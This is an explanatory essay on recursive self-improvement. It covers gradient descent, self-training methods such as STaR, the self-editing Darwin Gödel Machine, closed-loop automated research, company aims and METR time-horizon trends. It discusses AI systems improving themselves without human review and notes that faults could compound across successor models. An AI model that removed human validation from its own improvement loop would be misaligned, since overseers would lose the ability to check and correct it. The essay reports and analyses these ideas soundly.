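# Can gradient-based training produce self-improving AI, and how much do current systems contribute to their own development?

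## What gradient-based training changes, and what counts as self-improvement

Gradient-based training produces almost all of today's AI models, including the large language models that write text and computer code. Such a model is a neural network, a very long formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with weights that do nothing useful, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network can translate, write software or prove theorems, although nobody programmed those skills into it.

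In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design better ones still. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop of company researchers, academics and officials, reports that AI companies now use their own best models to help build the next ones. Some observers see this as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others think it is more like the move from paper to spreadsheets. The question is hard to settle partly because people use "self-improvement" for several quite different processes, which are also easy to confuse with the ordinary training that makes a model better.

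### Gradient descent with two weights

Suppose a model predicts how long a courier's trip will take. It multiplies the distance in kilometres by one weight and the number of stops by another, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1. One trip in the training data covered 1 kilometre with 2 stops and took 8 minutes. The model predicts 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 minutes, which is 5 minutes too low. A common measure of error squares this gap, giving an error of 25.

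The next step is to compute the gradient, the list of slopes that show how fast the error changes as each weight changes. For a squared error, each slope is 2 × (prediction − truth) × the input that the weight multiplies. The slope is 2 × (−5) × 1 = −10 for the distance weight and 2 × (−5) × 2 = −20 for the stop weight. We can check the first slope by raising the distance weight alone from 1 to 1.01. The prediction becomes 3.01 and the error falls by about 0.10 to 24.90, which is ten times the change in the weight. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight slightly reduces the error, and raising the stop weight reduces it about twice as much.

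Gradient descent updates each weight by subtracting the step size times the weight's slope. With a step size of 0.01, the distance weight becomes 1 − 0.01 × (−10) = 1.1 and the stop weight becomes 1 − 0.01 × (−20) = 1.2. Then the calculation starts again from the new weights.

| Updates so far | Distance weight | Stop weight | Prediction (minutes) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 25.00 |
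| 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 3.50 | 20.25 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 3.95 | 16.40 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.30 | 6.26 | 3.04 |

The weights are approaching 2 and 3, which predict this trip exactly, but weights of 4 and 2 would too. One trip isn't enough to determine which pair is right, so what the model learns depends heavily on which trips are in the data.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A language model is trained by the same procedure, but with billions of weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An update that raises this probability from 2% to 3% reduces the error from about 3.9 to about 3.5. *Understanding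 AI*, an introduction for programmers, compares the process to a big loop that adjusts the weights slightly on each pass. Knowing grammar, facts and how programming languages work helps with prediction, so the network learns some of each.

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, trains the model on its own attempts. Suppose a model tries the same algebra problem eight times and gets the right answer twice. In one common scheme, the program compares each attempt's score with the group's average, and a gradient step then makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. The score may come from a verifier, which is an external check on the answer such as a proof checker or a test suite, or from a second model trained to imitate human ratings. Either way, the model generates part of its own training data, unlike in pretraining on human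 text, but it does not choose the problems or the scoring rule.

### What a training run leaves fixed

Gradient descent changes the weights. An ordinary run leaves everything else where it was:

| Fixed during the run | In the courier example | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The recorded trips | The collected text, and later the practice problems |
| Objective | The squared gap in minutes | Next-token error, or the rule that scores attempts |
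| Architecture | Two inputs, each times a weight, then a sum | The number, size and wiring of the network's layers |
| Optimiser | "Subtract 0.01 times the slope" | The update rule and its schedule of step sizes |
| Training code | A few lines of arithmetic | Software that spreads the work over many chips |

People have traditionally chosen all of these, and much of AI research consists of choosing them well. Toner and colleagues divide the work roughly into two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and collect or generate datasets.

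In the courier model, a step size of 0.01 closes a tenth of the remaining gap with each update, and after ten updates the prediction is still 1.7 minutes off. A step size of 0.05 closes half the gap each time, which leaves the prediction off by about a third of a second after ten updates. (Above 0.2, the error grows.) Gradient descent on the model's two weights could not have made this improvement in how the model learns, because the step size is not one of the weights.

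*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on machines that act in the physical world, puts this in symbols. Let J be a score on some test. A learner L has improved if its later version L′ scores higher: J(L′) > J(L). A training procedure P has improved only if the new procedure P′ produces a better learner than P does from the same starting point L₀ with the same resources: J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)). A model can improve every day for months without any improvement in its training procedure.

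In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to two systems from the 1950s. Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, and Samuel's checkers program both improved through feedback on their performance. They class both as learning systems, not fully self-improving ones, because their learning algorithms never changed. Unlike networks trained in the ordinary way, some experimental networks learn parts of their own update rule.

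### Three processes that share a name

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, uses a much looser definition. It counts a system as self-improving if it helps produce a better version of itself or of its own outputs, with "better" defined by some evaluator. That includes a chatbot that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake, though this improvement doesn't last beyond the task. Three other processes have lasting effects.

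One is self-training, in which a model's weights improve from data that the model produced. In STaR, an early method, the model writes out its reasoning for a set of questions with known answers. A filter keeps the solutions that end in the right answer, ordinary training on those solutions gives new weights, and the cycle repeats. Each gain helps somewhat with the next, because the better model solves questions the earlier one couldn't, which gives the next round harder material to train on. But the questions, answer key, filter and training recipe stay the same, and the stock of questions with known answers limits how far the model can improve. Newer systems such as Absolute Zero loosen that limit by having the model write its own practice problems, while a program still checks the answers.

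A system can instead rewrite its scaffold and leave the weights alone. The scaffold is the program that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, making it an agent that can work through a task in many steps. Ren and colleagues write an agent at time t as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. Self-training changes θ and leaves Σ fixed. Scaffold rewriting does the reverse, and it is typically faster and easier to undo.

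The standard example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code, runs the edited version on coding tests, and archives promising versions as possible starting points for later rounds. One gain contributes to the next more directly than in STaR, because the system keeps what *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls "a modified agent that participates in the next improvement cycle". An agent that has become better at editing code should be better at editing its own. It is unclear how far this can go, because the edits change only the scaffold, while the model's weights and the tests stay the same.

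In the most ambitious process, a model does the research that produces a successor. It proposes changes to the data or the training recipe, writes the code, launches the runs, reads the results and decides what to keep. In principle, the model could change everything in the table of fixed things. The closest published case that Chen and colleagues found is A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system that ran all the post-training (the stages after pretraining) of a model with 30 billion weights. It completed four rounds over several weeks without human intervention. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed 8th of roughly 4,000.

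That is impressive, but people had specified the objective and the range of changes the system could try. The system also improved the 30-billion-weight model rather than itself. This improvement would help produce the next one only if that model, or another trained with the improved recipe, took over the research.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reasonably asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is fairly clearly an agent and its edited descendants. When one model designs another, the self is at most a line of models, or a whole company that includes models. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that the improvement comes from automating many separate research tasks, not from a single intelligence improving itself, as in the older picture.

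### What improves, and who checks it

Chen and colleagues sort the literature along two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in deployment (including its scaffold), its weights through a training phase, its evaluator, or the research process itself. The second is how closed the loop is, which depends on who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human "on the loop", an automatic signal such as a test suite checks the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

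By those definitions the three examples fall as follows.

| System | What improves | What stays fixed | Who validates |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Weights, through training | Scaffold, questions, answer key, recipe | Answer key, with people auditing |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Weights, coding tests | Coding tests, with people auditing |
| A-Evolve-Training | Research process | Objective, range of allowed changes | The system itself, for four rounds |

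A-Evolve-Training belongs in the closed row only with a qualification, because although nobody reviewed its changes during the run, people had decided what it should optimise. The two axes cannot show this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that classifying systems on these axes means taking the objective as given, without considering whether it is still the right one. The deployment category is also broad, since it includes both scaffold edits and methods that update weights while the system is in use.

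The papers are spread very unevenly across the grid. The survey includes 393 papers on improvement in deployment, 340 on training, 318 on evaluators and 139 on automated research, with another 60 on theory and safety. Almost all of the systems have a human on the loop, and closed loops are rare in every column. Some of this unevenness reflects how the survey sampled papers. Companies also publish only part of what they do, so the automated-research column may have few papers partly because much of that work happens in private.

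Chen and colleagues attach most weight to closed loops that improve their own evaluator, a category with very few examples. Such a system would rewrite its own definition of "better". They call improvement "bounded" when it is measured against a fixed outside evaluator, as nearly everything in the survey is, and "open-ended" when it also changes the criteria or the improvement process itself.

### Closed loops and recursion

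A closed loop need not be recursive. A program that tries a thousand step sizes overnight and keeps the best one needs no people, but it doesn't get better at searching. Recursive self-improvement is improvement by an AI system that also raises its ability, or its successor's, to make further improvements. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* offers a practical test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Repeated updates under a fixed rule do not pass, so STaR is at best a borderline case. The Darwin Gödel Machine passes, at least in the narrow field of coding agents.

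Recursion can also involve people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that could include AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and hardware, provided that each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. The paper cautions that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate such a loop. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), uses the term more narrowly, for the full automation of AI research with no human intervention.

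If people and models at a company build each new model together, and each new model speeds up that work, the process is already recursive improvement under the broad definition, but under AISI's it would not qualify until people were no longer involved. It is clearer to use separate terms for the two properties, calling a process "closed" if people don't take part and "recursive" if its gains lead to further gains.

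Training that changes only weights can produce a model able to write training code, and that code can launch a new run of gradient descent with better data or a better optimiser. The successor is also trained by gradient descent, but a model rather than a person made the choices that the run holds fixed. A limit on what a training run can alter therefore doesn't necessarily limit what the trained model can do. Whether gradient-based training can produce a model that is good enough at designing training runs is a separate question.

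The share of design work that models do today has to be measured, and it may differ from what is possible. Models might write most of a company's code while people make every choice that makes the next model better. A laboratory experiment could also be truly recursive but contribute nothing to any model in commercial use. At the end of November 2026, AISI said that agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects they propose and test ideas of their own. It said that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

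## Whether machine learning aims at autonomous self-improvement

The claim that machine learning aims at autonomous self-improvement may be about why researchers founded the field, what particular organisations say they want to build, or the field's methods, which have repeatedly automated work that people used to do. The evidence is quite different in each case.

### The founding purpose

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) gave the field its name. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues planned a two-month study by ten people, hoping to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, "and improve themselves". Self-improvement was also the fifth of their seven research topics. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself and that some existing schemes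 for this deserved further study, but their three-sentence entry describes none of them. Neural networks, the forerunners of today's models, were a separate topic, and the proposal does not connect them to self-improvement.

Five years earlier, Turing (1950) had proposed building a "child machine" and educating it, mainly to save labour. He guessed that a program able to pass as human in conversation would need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, writing it would take sixty people fifty years. A child's mind might need much less programming, and teaching could supply the rest.

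Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and thought it should go faster because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. In this plan the machine learns, but a person improves the design of the learner. Turing also said that learning changes only a machine's lesser rules, not its basic rules of operation. In one passage he went a little further, suggesting that a machine might discover for itself which methods of reasoning are quicker and then adopt them.

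Jürgen Schmidhuber is the clearest example of a researcher whose goal is self-improving AI. He has worked on it since the 1980s, and has long said that he wants to build one smarter than himself and then retire. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) cites several of his papers with "self-improvement" in their titles. His best-known design, the Gödel machine, is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the change will be beneficial. It relies on a search for proofs and doesn't need gradient descent. Nobody has built a practical one, because such proofs are extremely hard to find.

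The standard textbook definition of machine learning, from Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), is much more modest. A program learns from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For the courier model in the previous section, T is predicting trip times, P is the squared error and E is the recorded trips. Somebody outside the program chose all three. The definition allows for self-improvement, since T could be "designing better training runs", but it treats that task like any other.

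Most machine learning in everyday use also has a fixed purpose. A bank may retrain its card fraud model every night on new transactions, but it does so to detect fraud, not to produce a model that can design its own replacement. Self-improvement was one ambition of early AI, and a few researchers have devoted their careers to it, but it is not the aim of machine learning as a whole.

### What organisations say they want to build

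The claim is more accurate as a description of some present-day companies. Conitzer writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, and that AI companies are now starting to pursue it. Like the researchers in the previous section, these companies disagree about whether the term requires full autonomy, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

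OpenAI has the most specific target. In autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028 (The Information, 2025). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the intern goal. It defines this goal as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system planned for 2028 would set its own research questions and need less supervision, according to Fortune (2026).

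In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that its reasons for automating research "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue" and that it does not yet know how to get safely to full RSI. But it also called progress toward "aligned RSI" important for its mission. These statements are compatible if we separate the goal from its speed and degree of autonomy. OpenAI is trying to build an automated researcher that works under human supervision, but it has not committed to removing that supervision or to going as fast as it can.

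Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more a forecast than a statement of intent. It uses "recursive self-improvement" in the narrow, fully autonomous sense, and says the company's growing delegation of work to its models would lead there if taken far enough. Anthropic says this has not happened yet and is "not inevitable", but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In one future it considers, which it thinks unlikely, the trend stalls, perhaps because more computation and data can't produce good research judgement. In another, AI does most of the development work while people keep setting directions and judging results.

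Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, comes closest to the strong form of the claim. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* announced a laboratory dedicated to RSI and said that the company's systems must turn from static tools into autonomous researchers. A Sakana AI job advertisement describes the aim as moving from human-led research to "autonomous intelligence engines". Schmidhuber is the company's chief scientific adviser and is involved with the laboratory, which directly links his early programme to this one. Elon Musk has also seemed keen on autonomy. He said of xAI's Grok models in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop", ABC News reported.

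In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. It sorts self-improvement into five levels by how many of the decisions the AI makes (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). The right-hand column below adds a made-up example of a model that gets date calculations wrong.

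| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | People ask for practice problems about dates, and the model writes them |
| 2 | Diagnoses its weak spots and decides how to fix them | The model finds that it fails on dates and chooses to write the problems |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next | The model plans a whole course of study, with dates as one unit |
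| 4 | Decides how to adapt after deployment | The model meets an unfamiliar calendar in use and trains itself on it |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process | The model replaces practice problems with a training method of its own |

The researchers placed 491 existing papers on this scale. About 370 (75.4%) were at Levels 1 and 2, and only about 29 (5.9%) were at Level 5. A Level 5 label does not indicate whether a method works well, and the roadmap treats sustained gains over successive generations of models as an open problem. At Level 5, people can still set the objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto releases. Much like Turing, the researchers hope to save effort. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that they see self-improvement as a possible answer to the rising cost of developing models.

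The roadmap represents its authors' views, but interest in RSI does seem to have grown in China. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, has called RSI a critical pathway to artificial general intelligence. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that more and more Chinese scientists agree, although most don't envision a rapid explosion driven by software alone.

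### Work that the methods have taken over

Machine learning might also lead toward self-improvement without anyone intending it, if its methods keep automating the work of the people who use them. Image recognition is the usual example. Until about 2012, researchers wrote code to turn each photograph into a list of features, such as how often edges ran in each direction in each small patch. Training only set the weights of a final step, which combined the features into a label such as "cat" or "bus".

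In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a large network directly on pixels instead of hand-made features, so gradient descent also set the weights of the feature detectors. In that year's ImageNet competition, which allowed five guesses per photograph, their network missed 15.3% of the photographs and the runner-up missed 26.2%. Within a few years most researchers in the field had stopped using hand-made features.

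People still designed the network's architecture. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google automated part of that too. They trained one network, the controller, to propose designs for another. Their program trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy on images not used in its training, and used reinforcement learning to make the controller more likely to propose designs similar to those that had scored well. After testing about 12,800 designs, the program had found one about as accurate as the best that people had made for a standard set of small images.

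But Zoph and Le chose the building blocks that the controller could combine. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a classification by Roman Yampolskiy that counts architecture search as "weak" self-improvement because it optimises within a fixed framework, so its returns diminish. People, rather than architecture search, designed the transformer, the most important architecture of the past decade and the one that all current frontier models use. They published it in 2017, when automated search was already fashionable.

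The computer scientist Jeff Clune turned the historical pattern into a research programme in 2019. He argued that learned solutions eventually replace hand-designed ones in machine learning, and that researchers should therefore try to build an "AI-generating algorithm", which would learn how to produce general AI. It would have three parts:

- a search for better architectures
- learning of the learning algorithms themselves
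- automatic creation of the environments in which the AI learns.

These correspond fairly closely to the architecture, the optimiser and the data, all of which an ordinary training run leaves fixed. Clune contrasted this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and somebody later puts them together. He thought either approach might succeed first, but wrote that the machine learning community was committed to the manual one, so he asked it to invest more in the alternative. Clune's paper is therefore good evidence for the tendency, but it also suggests that the field was not already aiming at autonomy.

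It is less certain how far the pattern extends. Feature design and architecture design were both easy to score, because a program can quickly measure accuracy on held-out images. The Chinese roadmap gives a similar reason for treating coding as the clearest route to RSI, since tests give immediate feedback on a code change, whereas feedback in robotics or medicine is slow and expensive. There is no comparable score for whether a research problem is worth a year's work. At each step so far, people decided which piece of their work was worth automating next, then built the system that did it. The tendency is real, but it doesn't show that the remaining work will be automated too.

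### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews held in August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, who agreed to take part. Seven worked at frontier companies (those building the most capable models) and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

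Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same path, in which AI first gets very good at programming, then handles parts of research on its own and eventually runs whole research projects. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so predicting it does not mean they want it.

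The participants disagreed about what stands in the way. Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought gradual improvement would be enough, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas. One professor agreed with the company researchers and expected an enormous automated search over every choice that affects a model, essentially architecture search on a larger scale. A PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder. Sixteen raised technical doubts about explosive growth, and the constraint mentioned most often was limited computing power.

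Participants explained the split in several ways. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Others pointed out that believers tend to join these companies, which also have investors to impress. One participant said that raising the subject in universities risks getting you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The small number of outright sceptics is weak evidence of what researchers in general think, because Field and colleagues recruited partly by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and partly by asking participants to recommend others. The interviews are also more than a year old, and the agents available then were much weaker. They are better evidence on whether the field has a common aim. Participants at the frontier companies said that leaders encouraged regular discussion of recursive improvement,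 whereas the PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

Autonomous self-improvement is therefore an aim of particular organisations, not of machine learning as a field. Even among those organisations, only Sakana AI has made it the stated purpose of a whole laboratory, while OpenAI has scheduled an automated researcher that would work under human supervision.

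## The case that models trained as today will build their successors

I. J. Good set out the original argument in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself. The new machine could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

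A machine that designs better than people can improve on itself only if its own design is roughly what people could manage. This is an unstated assumption of Good's argument, and it is plausible because people would have built the machine. But Good compared the machine with one clever person, while thousands of people contribute to a modern AI model. A machine slightly better than the best single researcher might not outdo all of them together, although a company could run many copies of it. An intelligence explosion also requires the machines to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements become harder to find.

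### Seed AI and trained weights

Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite its own source code. It might start well below human ability, but each rewrite would make it a better programmer, which would help with the next rewrite.

A language model's skills are in its weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers, whereas this picture assumes that a program's intelligence is in its source code. The code that runs a model can be less than a thousand lines long, and rewriting it mostly makes the model faster or cheaper to run. A programmer can find the slow line in a sorting program, replace it and predict the result, but no single weight contains the rule for adding dates. Researchers can trace some of the computations inside a network, but nobody knows how to make a model much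 more capable by editing its weights by hand.

A model has no special access to its own weights. If it opened the weights file, it would find the same numbers an engineer would. To produce a more capable model, it would have to change the data or the training code and run gradient descent again, as people do.

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, the engineer Eric Drexler contrasts the "legacy view" of a single self-modifying program with the many specialised tools that automate research tasks today. For example, researchers used to work out gradient formulas by hand for each new family of models. Software such as Theano automated this work, which made new designs much easier to try. Tools that search for good training settings often use a tenth of the resources needed to try every combination. Other tools prepare data or write code for chips. Many of these tools are AI systems, so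 the research they speed up also improves them.

Drexler thinks removing one bottleneck brings only a small gain, while removing all of them would be a revolution. In his account, no tool has to be general, because software can also take over the task of coordinating the tools, and no system needs to understand or edit itself. But the process can become fully automatic only if tools can eventually do every essential task.

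### The incremental-progress argument

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made the modern case in June 2026, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They accept that people still choose which problems to work on, and that today's training methods might never produce a model that can choose them well. But they argue that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

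Training makes models good at AI development because code and experiments often give results that a program can check. Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, making a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Favaro and Clark warn that these multiples depend on how slow the starting code was, so they are a better measure of progress between models than of real savings. The model works in a small research loop, trying a change, measuring the result and trying again, although people set the goal.

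The human share of the work then shrinks gradually. Early chatbots wrote code snippets that engineers pasted into their files. Later agents edited whole files, and current ones run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Favaro and Clark compare this to a career. A new employee fixes a broken button, a more experienced one finds out why the network is slow, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. Models now do much of the first two kinds of work. Even if they never learn the third, a person who spends nearly all day setting directions can steer far more work than before.

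The policy writer Dean Ball illustrates the same point in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* with an imaginary company that has 1,000 technical staff. Of these, 800 look for small gains within current methods and 200 investigate new ones. Both groups mostly write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and models can already do a large part of this work. Ball thinks that models rarely have great research insights, but he doubts that they need to. A brilliant researcher with many automated junior researchers could test ideas that would otherwise be impractical to test.

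Ball is less sure how much faster progress would become. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that small improvements add up to about a fourfold increase each year in what a company can get from the same computation. If this scaled with the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would produce a fortyfold increase. Ball considers that unlikely, and also discusses eightfold and 4.8-fold increases, in case people were already finding most of the available improvements.

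### One cycle, step by step

A model could produce its successor without editing any weights. Suppose a company's current model, A, does badly on long debugging jobs. After reading its test results, A proposes three changes to the training recipe: removing near-duplicate web pages, adding records of long debugging sessions, and using a larger step size. It writes the code for each change, trains small networks with each recipe, and measures their next-token error on debugging records that it kept out of the training data.

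| Recipe | Error of small networks | Error of networks ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Duplicates removed | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| Debugging records added | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| Larger step size | 1.49 | Not tried |

Repeated runs of the same recipe differ by about 0.01, so the result for the larger step size could easily be luck, and A drops that change. At ten times the size, removing duplicates barely helps, but the debugging records still reduce the error by 0.05. A picks the recipe with the debugging records and launches the full run. Gradient descent then trains a new network, B, from random starting weights. If B does better than A on the company's tests, B runs the next cycle. The process is recursive if B's skill at debugging makes it better at running experiments.

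A needs judgement as well as coding skill. It has to choose which changes to try, predict whether a gain in a small network will carry over to one a thousand times larger, and assess whether a lower error on these records means that B will be better at the job.

### The length of tasks that models complete

Much of the confidence in this view comes from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which rates each task by how long it takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It runs each AI agent six times per task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task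 length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

A simple version of the curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the agent should succeed on 89% of 1-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 2 hours. The hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and agents that succeed usually finish much faster.

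| Model | Date of release or measurement | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

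On an earlier set of tasks, METR (2026) found that the time horizon of AI models, the length of the tasks they can complete, doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 131 days from 2023 onward. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That estimate comes from a new set of tasks, many of them much longer, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used to extend the measurements.

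The individual horizons are quite uncertain, but their growth rate is steadier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because the task set then contained few tasks hard enough for it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, put the doubling time at about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

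Forecasts based on the older, slower trend have been too low. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, the length of a work week.

### What extrapolation assumes

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold a year. A horizon of one work week would grow to ten weeks after one year and to a hundred weeks, or about two years of work, after two years. A model that could finish two-year projects half the time might well be able to develop its own successor, but only if several assumptions hold.

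The case depends on the growth staying exponential. METR sees no sign of a slowdown, and found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and according to the reanalysis with the 4.3-month estimate, the data can't be used to distinguish between different growth curves.

The extrapolation also assumes that multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Early progress may have been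 rapid partly because difficulty barely rose with length up to 30 minutes. Models are now far past that length, so this finding gives no particular reason to expect a slowdown.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the tasks resemble AI research. Most of METR's older tasks are self-contained software problems that a program can score, and METR says the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with company data on real work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A large gap today would delay automation by only a few years if both horizons grew at the same rate, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October.

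### Three futures and the question of judgement

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls because of weak research judgement or a shortage of chips and electricity, although none of the capabilities they measure has levelled off yet. In the second, AI does most of the work under human direction. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or more, but the steps that people still perform, such as code review, would limit its pace (Amdahl's law). In the third, models design their successors themselves, the supply of computing power largely determines the speed of progress, and people mainly oversee and verify. Faults in one model's behaviour could then grow worse with each successor.

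Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to the future in which people keep setting directions. Others expect full automation soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They moved their forecasts earlier after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

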